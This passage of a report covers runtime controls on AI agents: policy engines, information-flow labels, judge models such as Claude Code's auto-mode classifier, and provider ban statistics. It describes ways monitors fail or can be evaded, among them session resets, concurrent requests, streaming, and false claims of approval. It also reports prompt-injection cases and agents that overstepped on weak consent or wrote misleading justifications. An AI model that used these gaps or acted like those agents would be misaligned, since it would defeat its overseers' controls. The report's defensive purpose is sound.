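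Dogwood suits rule 2 but not rule 3, at least in AWS's service. A time window there can last at most 24 hours, and the history covers only one session. InfoQ reports that calendar-based windows are planned, but a month of refunds would still span many sessions. The payment system is a better place to enforce rule 3, because it has a record of every refund, including those that human clerks issue.

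### Gaps in the history

A stateful monitor is reliable only if its record of earlier actions is complete. In AWS's service, the calling application chooses the session ID and can start a new session with an empty history at any time. AWS warns that a limit on calls per session therefore doesn't protect against a determined caller. The retailer's own software should set the ID, so that neither the model nor the customer can change it. Routine administration can also end sessions. For example, adding or changing a temporal rule ends all active sessions under that policy engine.

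Limits need more durable records than prerequisites do. If the monitor loses its record of the identity check under rule 2, the customer has to repeat the check, which is annoying but safe. But if it loses the history for a spending limit, the total returns to zero and the customer can collect another $300.

Another gap appears when several agents share the work. Suppose the customer-service agent checks a customer's identity and passes the case to a delivery agent, which changes the address. If the delivery agent has a separate session, its monitor has no record of the check. If each agent keeps its own refund total, the customer can get $300 from each.

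AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a signed token that carries the session and the original caller's identity from one gateway or agent to the next. This works automatically only between AWS's own components within one AWS account and region. If a request passes through the retailer's own servers, the retailer has to write code that forwards the token.

Caps on totals are harder to enforce when requests arrive together. InfoQ describes AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers and all three requests arrive before any transfer completes, the total is zero each time and the engine allows all three. If the rule adds up requested transfers, the engine denies the third. The two versions differ by a single word, and both give the right answer when the transfers arrive one after another.

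The retailer could have the same problem with four $90 refunds. AWS's gateway processes only one authorisation request at a time within a session, but a customer chatting on both a phone and a laptop may have two sessions. The payment system should therefore check the total and reserve the amount in a single step that no other refund can interrupt, which ordinary databases support. If the payment later fails, the system should release the reservation so that the failed refund doesn't count against the customer's limit and cause false blocks.

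### Labels that travel with the data

Rule 5, which keeps unreleased financial results inside the company, depends on what an outgoing message contains and where that content came from. A crude way to enforce it is to restrict the agent once it has read anything confidential. AWS gives the example of a healthcare agent that, after opening a patient's record, may not contact any outside service for the rest of the session. The retailer could do the same for an agent that opens the finance folder, but the agent then couldn't email a supplier about kettles. The results could also still leave the company if the agent saved a summary in a shared file and another session sent that file out.

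Information-flow control is more precise. The system attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label through every step, so that it can check the label at the exit. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe such a system from Microsoft, called FIDES. One kind of label in their model lists the people who may read the data. At the retailer, it could work like this:

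1. The spreadsheet with the results has the label {Ana, Ben, Chloe}. A memo about next year's budget has the label {Ben, Chloe, Dev}.
2. The agent writes a summary of both. Only people who may read both sources may read the summary, so its label is the intersection, {Ben, Chloe}.
3. The agent tries to email the summary. The policy engine allows this only if every recipient is on the list, so an email to Ben goes out and an email to a journalist doesn't.

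A filter that searches outgoing emails for figures from the spreadsheet would miss a paraphrase such as "You'll like our numbers this quarter". In the basic form of FIDES, the model's output inherits the labels of everything in its context, so this sentence would carry the spreadsheet's label. The engine would block it without anyone having to judge whether it reveals the results.

However, the engine also blocks harmless sentences. Once the spreadsheet is in the model's context, even a reply about a late parcel gets the spreadsheet's label. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced which words, so the system has to assume that all of them did. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict approach, in which the system estimates which messages influenced a response and regenerates it using only those messages.

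FIDES mostly avoids the problem by keeping data away from the main model. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, the system stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. An agent can therefore forward a report without reading it. If the task requires a summary of the report, a second model without any tools writes it, and the system stores the summary in another labelled variable.

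When the main model needs information about the hidden data to choose its next step, the second model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A single yes or no can carry very little confidential information and leaves almost no room for a planted instruction, so the policy can be less strict about it than about free text. Rule 5 still requires care, because the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Did we make a profit?" can itself be confidential.

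FIDES also doesn't stop leaks through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the agent publishes a fixed notice cancelling the staff party only if the spreadsheet shows bad results. The notice contains nothing from the spreadsheet, but readers who know this can guess that the results were bad. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent such leaks, because doing so would mean forbidding nearly every action with a visible effect once the agent has read anything confidential.

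### What FIDES costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. It measures resistance to prompt injection, so the tests relied mainly on a second kind of label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted. The engine blocks consequential actions, such as a payment, if untrusted text influenced the decision to take them. With no attack under way, agents using GPT-4o completed these shares of the tasks:

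| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of checks. A business that has no such checks yet would care more that FIDES completes 34 points fewer than the agent in the first row. A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Today's models may do better still, but part of the loss would remain with any model, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are designed to prevent.

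In return, the checks stopped every attack, whereas the ordinary agent without them fell for 152 injections. However, the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly. A company has to choose its labels without knowing what attackers will do. If somebody at the retailer saves the quarterly results in a folder without a label, the engine will let the agent email them to anyone.

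The experiments also provide little evidence about the kind of accidental leak rule 5 is meant to prevent, because the attacks were all prompt injections. For the retailer, the simplest use of labels may be a separate agent that can't send anything outside the company, for the few employees who need AI help with the results. Research on more general agents continues. *Flowsh* (2026), for example, presents a command shell with information-flow control.

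### Duties that blocking cannot enforce

An agent breaks rule 2 or rule 3 at a definite moment, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties and often summarise them as "nothing bad happens". Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties.

Suppose the retailer adds a rule that the agent must eventually answer every complaint. A monitor could never establish that the agent has broken this rule, because the agent could still answer later, however long the customer has waited. Stopping the agent would not enforce the rule either, because the agent would then never answer.

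If a rule sets a deadline, such as requiring the agent to answer within 24 hours, the monitor can detect a violation. To prevent one, the monitor has to be able to take action itself, because blocking can't stop a violation that consists of the agent doing nothing.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed that a monitor able to suppress actions and insert new ones can enforce some rules that go beyond safety properties. Such a monitor can hold an action back until the rest of the sequence is acceptable. For example, it could delay the entry "complaint closed" until the agent has sent the customer a reply. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, examine which time-dependent rules a monitor can enforce if it can suppress and cause actions. Such a monitor could send a complaint to a manager if it is still unanswered after 23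 hours.

Dogwood can't do this yet, since its rules only allow or deny a request. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. A research system called AgentSpec already offers more responses. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a chosen action, or have the model reconsider. The agent's attempt to finish its task can trigger a rule, so the retailer could use AgentSpec to send any complaint still open at that point to a manager.

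AgentSpec has no built-in way to express "within the past hour" or a running total. Its conditions are ordinary Python functions that can read the agent's earlier steps, so a developer could write rule 2 or a limit within one task by hand. This is more flexible than Dogwood, but each function can contain its own mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a robot or drive a car. They gave the coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which is about right without two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the bug in question. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they were harmless.

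The rules stopped the robot from carrying out any hazardous tasks in ten categories, including one in which it had previously carried out 79% of such tasks. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, which seems a modest drop. The driving agent obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios. However, people wrote the coding and robot rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results are close to a best case. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of risky programs in new test cases and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

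The retailer may not need any of these systems for the complaints rule. A scheduled program could search the complaints database every hour and send any unanswered complaint older than 23 hours to a member of staff. This would work even if the agent had crashed, whereas AgentSpec would never be triggered. But the program can only check whether the agent replied. The database would show a complaint about a broken blender as answered even if the agent had replied with a link to the delivery times page.

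## Classifiers and language models as judges of policy

Some checks depend on the meaning of the text, such as whether a reply to a complaint about a broken blender answers it or just links to the delivery times page. A judge model can do this kind of check by reading the rule along with the text. So can a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to sort text into fixed categories. Both are less predictable than a policy engine, so a business that uses either needs to know how often it is wrong and whether it mostly blocks too much or too little.

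### Fixed categories and written policies

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the older design. People label thousands of messages as safe or unsafe under a policy, and developers train a classifier on the labels. The classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe messages have in common, because it never receives the policy itself. It is fast and cheap to run, but must be retrained when the policy changes.

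Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was an early classifier built on a language model. Meta trained it to sort users' messages and chatbots' replies into six categories of harm, such as violence and criminal planning. Developers could edit the category descriptions in its prompt, but its training examples came from the original six. None of those categories covers unrequested vouchers, which the retailer's rule 4 forbids.

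OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model in two sizes, is an example of the second design. It takes a policy and a piece of text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The retailer could give it rule 4, and later reword the rule, without training the model. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model when its verdicts matched those of human experts.

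OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | All policies right at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
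| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The first column understates the models' accuracy on a single policy, because the test gave the model several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every one. A judge that is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time, if its errors were independent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't work out the accuracy for a single one. The other two columns use F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, so it doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly false blocks or missed violations.

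OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. This matters more to a large platform than to the retailer, which is unlikely to have that many labelled requests for vouchers. OpenAI does not seem to have released a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard. In March 2026 it published *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, a set of ready-made policies written as prompts for the same model.

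### Google's semantic governance policies

Google puts a judge model into its gateway for agents with a service called semantic governance policies, which was still a preview in November 2026. Google Cloud describes the process, which at the retailer would go like this:

1. The agent sends the conversation to its model through the gateway, with a token that identifies the agent.
2. The model responds with a tool call. The gateway intercepts this response before it reaches the agent, and uses the token to look up the rules for that agent.
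3. The gateway passes the case to the judge, which works from the user's current request, the chat history, the rules, the list of tools and the proposed call.
4. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for, and whether it complies with the rules. It uses the rules as written, with no translation into a formal language.
5. If the call passes both checks, the response goes on to the agent unchanged. If it fails either one, the service replaces it with a denial message, in the format that the agent expects from its model. The agent never receives the tool call, so it has nothing to run.

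AWS's gateway stops a call on its way to the tool. Google's check comes earlier and covers any tool the model proposes to use, but it would not cover an action that the agent's own code takes without calling the model.

Unlike an ordinary policy engine, the judge also checks whether a call matches the user's intent. If a user asks for a summary of a calendar and the model proposes to send an email, the judge should deny the call even if no rule mentions email. This helps against planted instructions. But it does little to protect the retailer from its own customers, because the customer is the agent's user, and an undeserved $900 refund is what a customer who asks for one wants. The written rules have to provide that protection.

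Google's main example is close to the retailer's rule 5. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule allows quarterly results to go only to company addresses until their official release, however urgent the request or senior the person asking. The judge allows an email to the company's controller but denies one to an outside investor with a copy to a private Gmail account. In a third case, the agent reads a document with hidden text that tells it to delete some forecasts. The rule doesn't cover deletions, but the intent check denies the call because the user never asked for any.

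A judge like this could in principle recognise that "you'll like our numbers this quarter" gives the results away. It also needs no labels on the data, so it might catch results that somebody saved in the wrong folder. Google describes what the judge should do in these three cases but doesn't report how often the judge does so.

Google is fairly open about the judge's limits. The verdicts come from a language model, so the same call may pass one day and fail the next. The judge can also use only the facts it receives, so Google advises putting facts such as the date of the earnings release into the agent's instructions. If the retailer then postpones the release by a week and nobody updates the date, the judge may let the results out early.

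The service also can't check streamed responses, which arrive a few words at a time. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a streamed response produces either an error or no verdict. A developer who turns on streaming to make the chat feel faster could therefore remove the check by accident. Even without streaming, the judge examines only tool calls, so it would miss a voucher the agent offers in the chat.

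Google Cloud's advice on writing rules contains a more worrying example, in which a marketing agent may not start a campaign without a manager's approval. The user writes that a vice-president has approved the budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation now documents an approval. Google Cloud presents this as the system working properly, although the judge has only the user's word for the approval. The retailer should not enforce rule 1 this way, since any customer can type that a manager has agreed to the refund.

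### Error rates on an organisation's own rules

Most published tests of judges concern harmful content, such as threats or instructions for weapons, and few cover rules that companies write for themselves. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can tell an authorised action from an identical unauthorised one. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has the authority to issue it, but forbidden once that authority is withdrawn.

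The first test has 160 cases in ordinary language, 80 that security experts labelled permitted and 80 that they labelled forbidden. The second has 1,215 requests under formal policies, where the correct answer comes from Cedar or a similar engine, OpenFGA.

| Judge | Test | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Ordinary language | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
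| gpt-oss-safeguard | Ordinary language | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Three smaller set-ups | Ordinary language | 6 to 17 of 80 | 8 to 15 of 80 |
| Qwen3Guard | Ordinary language | 72 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Formal policies | 1 of 448 (0.2%) | 10 of 767 (1.3%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Formal policies | At most 18 of 448 (4%) | 174 of 767 (23%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Formal policies | 261 of 448 (58%) | At most 111 of 767 (14%) |

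A classifier with fixed categories of harmful content, like Qwen3Guard, doesn't suit such rules. Qwen3Guard approved nearly everything, because a refund isn't harmful content even if nobody authorised it.

The results for gpt-oss-safeguard are probably the most useful for a buyer. The model made no errors on the first test but wrongly denied almost a quarter of the permitted requests on the second. In one case it denied an employee access to an expense claim she had submitted, because it failed to infer her permission from two others. A good score on someone else's rules is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will apply the buyer's own. Formal policies are also a somewhat unfair test, since a company that has them would use a policy engine, which gets every case right.

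The system in these experiments blocked some actions by default because it had no usable verdict from the judge. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured report with findings and evidence, software could not read the format in between 117 and 124 of the 160 cases, and the system blocked them all. In one such run, it blocked all 80 forbidden actions, 58 of them only because the output was unreadable, and let through just 10 of the 80 permitted actions. When the researchers forced the output into the right format, 71 permitted actions got through and still no forbidden ones, so a team that counts only the violations it stopped would rate the two versions as equally good.

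### The judge behind Claude Code's auto mode

The best public figures for a judge in daily use come from Claude Code. Its auto mode replaces the person who clicks "approve" with a model, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the model a classifier, but the model works from a written policy, so it is a judge model in the sense used here. Its prompt has three parts that users can edit: more than twenty rules about what to block, some exceptions, and a description of which systems to trust.

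Ordinary code handles the easy cases first. It lets the agent read files and edit files within the project, and sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the judge. The judge, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks, it reviews the case again, this time reasoning before it answers.

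| | False blocks: 10,000 real calls | Missed: 52 real dangerous actions | Missed: 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it was measured on cases where an agent had really overstepped. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

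In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good. The retailer could have the same difficulty with rule 4, where the judge must decide whether "what are you going to do about this?" is a request for compensation.

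Anthropic shows the judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's text because an agent might write a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had already agreed. It also leaves out tool results, since attackers can plant instructions there. Adding both made the judge worse at catching dangerous actions. When given only the tool calls, the judge caught the most but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The same choice would suit rule 4, with the judge shown the customer's messages and the proposed voucher but not the agent's statement that the customer wanted one.

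Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares a later version of the judge with human reviewers. A research firm hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and, at some point in each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

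The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer with a live database would probably be more careful. The judge's 89% may also overstate its performance, because a test with only dangerous commands doesn't penalise false blocks, and Anthropic gives no new rate for those. Still, the difference is large. Adding a human reviewer would not have helped much, since the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the judge missed.

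Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, spent two weeks attacking the judge with invented cases. Anthropic then gave the judge more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The judge also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement was not limited to known attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

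False blocks do less damage in Claude Code than in many other systems. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the retailer's judge wrongly blocks a voucher, there may be no other way to give the customer one, so the agent should be able to pass the case to a manager.

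### When the wording changes the verdict

The way a policy is written affects a judge model's verdicts. Palla and colleagues (2025), whose paper on content moderation shares the title *Policy-as-Prompt* with Kholkar and Ahuja's, say that language models are sensitive to a prompt's structure and formatting, regardless of whether it states the policy accurately. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in a policy's wording or presentation can change the decision on the same post.

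Jing and colleagues measured a related effect by keeping the rules and cases the same while varying how they asked for the verdict and the format they required. In five of six runs, moving from a simple question to a structured report in an enforced format made the judge accept some permitted requests it had denied and deny others it had accepted. The net change in permitted requests accepted ranged from three fewer to 27 more, out of 80. The total can therefore improve even when some customers who used to get a correct answer now get a wrong one.

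Google advises writing rules in complete sentences with exact limits, using the same terms as the tools, and avoiding weak phrases such as "try to avoid". Its example of a bad rule is "Don't give money back to angry shoppers outside of regular business hours". This rule uses "money" when the tool's field is called "refund_amount", doesn't define "angry", and gives no time zone for the hours. Google's service also cuts off each tool's description after 750 characters, so a warning at the end of a long description never reaches the judge.

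For rule 4, the retailer might write: "Disallow issue_voucher unless the customer has asked for compensation, in any words or language. A complaint, or a question about an existing voucher or refund, is not a request for compensation." With this rule, the model would probably classify correctly most of the twelve messages that the keyword lists misclassified, including the Spanish one. The retailer should test this by running each message several times, and repeat the test whenever anyone edits the rule or the provider updates the model.

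*Case as Judge* proposes a way to avoid the problem. Its system compares a new post with stored, labelled cases and takes a vote among all those that are similar enough, without a language model interpreting the policy. When the policy changes, people relabel the affected cases. This is a little like a court following precedent, and the retailer could use its managers' decisions on doubtful requests as cases. The difficulty is then in measuring similarity, because requests with opposite meanings, such as "I want compensation" and "I don't want compensation", can share most of their words.

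### Why most flags can be false

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose agents make 1,000,000 tool calls, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, break a rule. Suppose also that a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted calls. It would correctly flag 900 calls and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 permitted ones, so only 8.3% of its 10,890 flags would be real violations.

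In general, if a share *p* of calls are violations, and the judge catches a share *c* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

share of flags that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is small, the result depends much more on *f* than on *c*. The first row below is the original example, and each of the others changes one thing.

| Calls judged | Violations | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags | Real flags |
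|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 900 (8.3%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 10,980 | 990 (9.0%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.4% | 4,896 | 900 (18.4%) |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 1,090 | 900 (82.6%) |

A judge that catches nearly every violation hardly improves the share of flags that are correct. A false-block rate of 0.4%, the rate Anthropic reported, roughly doubles that share, but four in five flags are still false. The share improves by far the most in the last row, without a better judge. In that scenario, all 1,000 violations are unrequested vouchers, and ordinary code sends only the 20,000 voucher calls to the judge.

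How much the false flags matter depends on how the retailer uses them. If managers spend three minutes on each of the 10,890 flags, they need about 545 hours, nearly all of it for legitimate calls. If each flag blocks the call, 9,990 legitimate calls fail. If the retailer only wants a sample of suspicious cases to study, one real violation in every twelve flags may be good enough, because a random sample of calls would contain about one in a thousand. The flags also don't show how many violations the judge missed, in this case 100, so estimating that number takes a separate method.

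OpenAI and Anthropic both use two stages partly for this reason. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over everything and uses Safety Reasoner to review only what they flag, which also saves money. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

### Code wherever possible, or a judge

Developers disagree about how much of this work a judge should do. Some would use code for every rule that code can express. Aguardic argues that fixed rules take under ten milliseconds and handle most checks, so developers should use a model only for rules about meaning. The company has an interest in this argument because it sells policy software, but Hong and colleagues' finding that code could enforce three-quarters of requirements supports it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes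 that a policy in a prompt is not stable enough on its own to give the guarantees people expect, but adds that the approach still tempts people because it looks so easy.

A judge has to read what customers write, so a customer can also try to manipulate it through their wording, which wouldn't work on a program that compares an amount with $100.

Supporters of language-model judges also argue, reasonably, that some rules, such as rule 4, depend on meaning that neither a tool call nor a keyword list captures. Google adds that some business rules are too complex, or change too often, to code, and that a judge lets a compliance officer write them in plain English without waiting for a developer. OpenAI makes a similar case for new kinds of harm, which have too few examples to train a classifier.

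Google's examples weaken its case somewhat. The rules it recommends as effective limit servers to certain regions for at most 72 hours, and account credits to $50. A developer could write either limit in a few lines of Cedar, which would enforce it every time. Google warns that vague rules, which code can't express, also work badly with a judge. The rule about quarterly results is a better example, because the list of permitted addresses is exact but recognising the results takes judgement.

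For the retailer, rules 1 to 3 clearly belong in code. Rule 4 needs a judge, unless the retailer adds the button that turns a request into a click. Rule 5 needs both code and a judge. The convenience of plain English is a reasonable argument for using a judge as a stopgap, such as when a manager announces a new limit and the developers need a week to code it, but not for leaving the limit there permanently.

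### Scores inside rules

The two approaches can also work together in a single rule. In AWS's gateway, a Cedar rule can call a classifier and compare its score with a threshold. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, tested this in July. The rule below adapts one of Jinno's examples and holds back a reply that seems to contain an email address, which might belong to another customer:

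```
suppressOutput (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"CustomerService___POST:/invocations",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the retailer's gateway>"
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(["EMAIL"], [context.output.text])
    .maxConfidenceScore()
    .greaterThan(decimal("0.5"))
};
```

The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and a Cedar rule compares it with a threshold to decide whether to block the reply. With a lower threshold, the rule misses fewer addresses but blocks more harmless replies. AWS's default thresholds are 0.2 for violent and other harmful content and for sensitive information, and 0.4 for attempts to manipulate the model. Jinno recommends running the rule in log-only mode first and choosing a threshold from the recorded scores.

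The score for the same text can vary. In one of Jinno's tests, the gateway blocked the same violent Japanese sentence three times out of four, probably because its score was close to 0.2. The rules can also fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The rule on outgoing text blocked every reply that the agent streamed. When one rule covered two model services, the gateway blocked every request to one of them, including harmless ones, because it could not find the text to check. This error at least blocks requests, whereas a faulty prohibition in plain Cedar can let through requests it should block.

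AWS's classifiers cover harmful content, manipulation and sensitive information, so they can't help with rule 4. With its own gateway, the retailer could get the missing fact from a judge model. Its software would ask the judge one narrow question, whether the customer has asked for compensation, and add the answer to the request as a score from 0 to 100:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"customer-service",
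  action == Action::"issue_voucher",
  resource
)
when { context.request_score >= 80 && context.input.amount <= 2000 };
```

The judge then decides only the part that needs judgement, while code limits each voucher to $20 (2,000 cents). If a customer persuades the judge, the retailer loses at most $20 per voucher. As in the safer version of rule 1, a missing score leads to a denial. The software could also require the judge to quote the customer's request, and check that the quote appears in one of the customer's messages.

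Another way to combine checks is to allow an action only if two judges both approve it. This can catch one judge's mistaken approvals, but every additional judge adds its own false blocks. In Jing and colleagues' test on formal policies, Qwen3.5-27B alone approved one forbidden request. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard as a second judge stopped that request but also blocked 171 permitted ones that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed.

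## How AI providers enforce usage policies on their customers

An AI provider has millions of customers it has never met, whereas the retailer knows its staff by name and chooses which tools its agent has. Most of the provider's rules concern what customers are trying to do. For example, Anthropic forbids phishing and OpenAI forbids scams. A program can check the retailer's $100 limit because it is a number, but these two rules contain no number to check.

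Harm may also be visible only across many requests. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their owners posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. A flattering message to a stranger looks suspicious only when the same account writes hundreds like it. The owners also used other tools, including social media accounts, so OpenAI's records would have covered only part of what they did.

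A provider has one advantage over the retailer because every request to a model on the provider's own servers passes through its systems, while an employee can avoid the retailer's gateway by using a private phone.

### From written policy to ban

Both companies train their models to refuse some requests, so a model will often refuse to help with phishing. But training, like an instruction in a system prompt, only makes a forbidden response less likely, which is why both companies add checks outside the model.

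| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring, and real-time safeguards that block or limit outputs | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, file matching and user reports |
| Lighter penalties | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension | Warning, limits on access or on sharing content |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of access | Loss of access |
| Appeal | A form for users who log in | Email or customer support |
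| Public reporting | Six-monthly totals of bans and appeals | Reports on selected cases of misuse |

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that staff may review flagged content before the company acts, and that penalties depend partly on how serious the violation is and whether the customer has broken the rules before. The page gives no totals for bans or appeals. It says only that OpenAI "may" tell customers why it acted, so some customers may have to appeal without knowing what they did wrong.

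Under Anthropic's policy, a real-time block does not by itself indicate a violation. This is sensible because a ban should require more evidence than a block. A mistaken block deprives a customer of one answer, while a mistaken ban can shut down a business's whole service.

For businesses that connect their own software to Claude, warnings depend on the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. If the retailer built its customer-service agent on Claude, all its shoppers would reach Anthropic through one account. One shopper who tried to get the agent to write malware would probably not trigger a warning, but many such shoppers might, and the warning would go to the retailer. The retailer should therefore keep its own record of which shopper sent which message. Anthropic can also pause a whole organisation because of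 unusual activity, which locks out members who have done nothing wrong until someone there requests a review.

### Counting bans and appeals

The latest totals are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The 2025 figures come from the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of the same page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
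| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026. Misuse may have increased, but Anthropic may also have gained customers, improved its detection, or closed large batches of accounts that a few groups had opened automatically. The totals count accounts, not people, and include bans for breaking the terms of service as well as the usage policy, or for coming from a country Anthropic doesn't serve. A student who used Claude for homework in such a country has probably harmed nobody. The August 2025 edition mentions only violations of the usage policy, so the first row may not count the same things as the others.

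The totals also say nothing about misuse that Anthropic missed. A provider that detected nothing would report no bans at all.

Appeals are a poor guide to how many bans were mistaken. Anthropic reversed 0.4% of the bans in the last row, but only about 3.5% of bans were appealed, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. If the same share of all bans were wrong, Anthropic would have closed about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The real number could be much lower, since people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. But Anthropic warns that its replies are slower than usual, so some appeals may still be waiting for a decision. Reviewing a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, would give a much better estimate.

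Anthropic also made 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 84% came from hash-matching, in which a program compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known child abuse images. A program can enforce a ban on these images well because they are illegal whatever the user wants them for, whereas most of a provider's rules depend much more on the user's purpose.

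### A nurse, a novelist and a poisoner

A judge model that reads only a user's question has to treat everyone who types the same words alike, whatever their reasons. For example, a nurse whose patient has taken a double dose, a novelist writing a murder scene and someone planning a poisoning might all ask a chatbot how much of a common heart drug would kill an adult, and how quickly. Kang and colleagues' proof about identical tool calls applies here too.

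Asking for a reason doesn't help much, since the poisoner can claim to be a nurse. Refusing everyone would deny the nurse and the novelist information that all three can find in any pharmacology textbook. The model could also give a partial answer, such as the warning signs of an overdose and what to do about one. That would help the nurse but probably not the novelist.

A longer record provides more evidence. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who ask the question is a poisoner, and that poisoners are 100 times as likely as others to ask certain follow-up questions, such as whether a blood test would detect the drug. If each follow-up were independent evidence, the probability would change like this:

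| Suspicious follow-ups | Probability that the user is a poisoner |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| One | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | About 1 in 11 |
| Three | About 10 in 11 |

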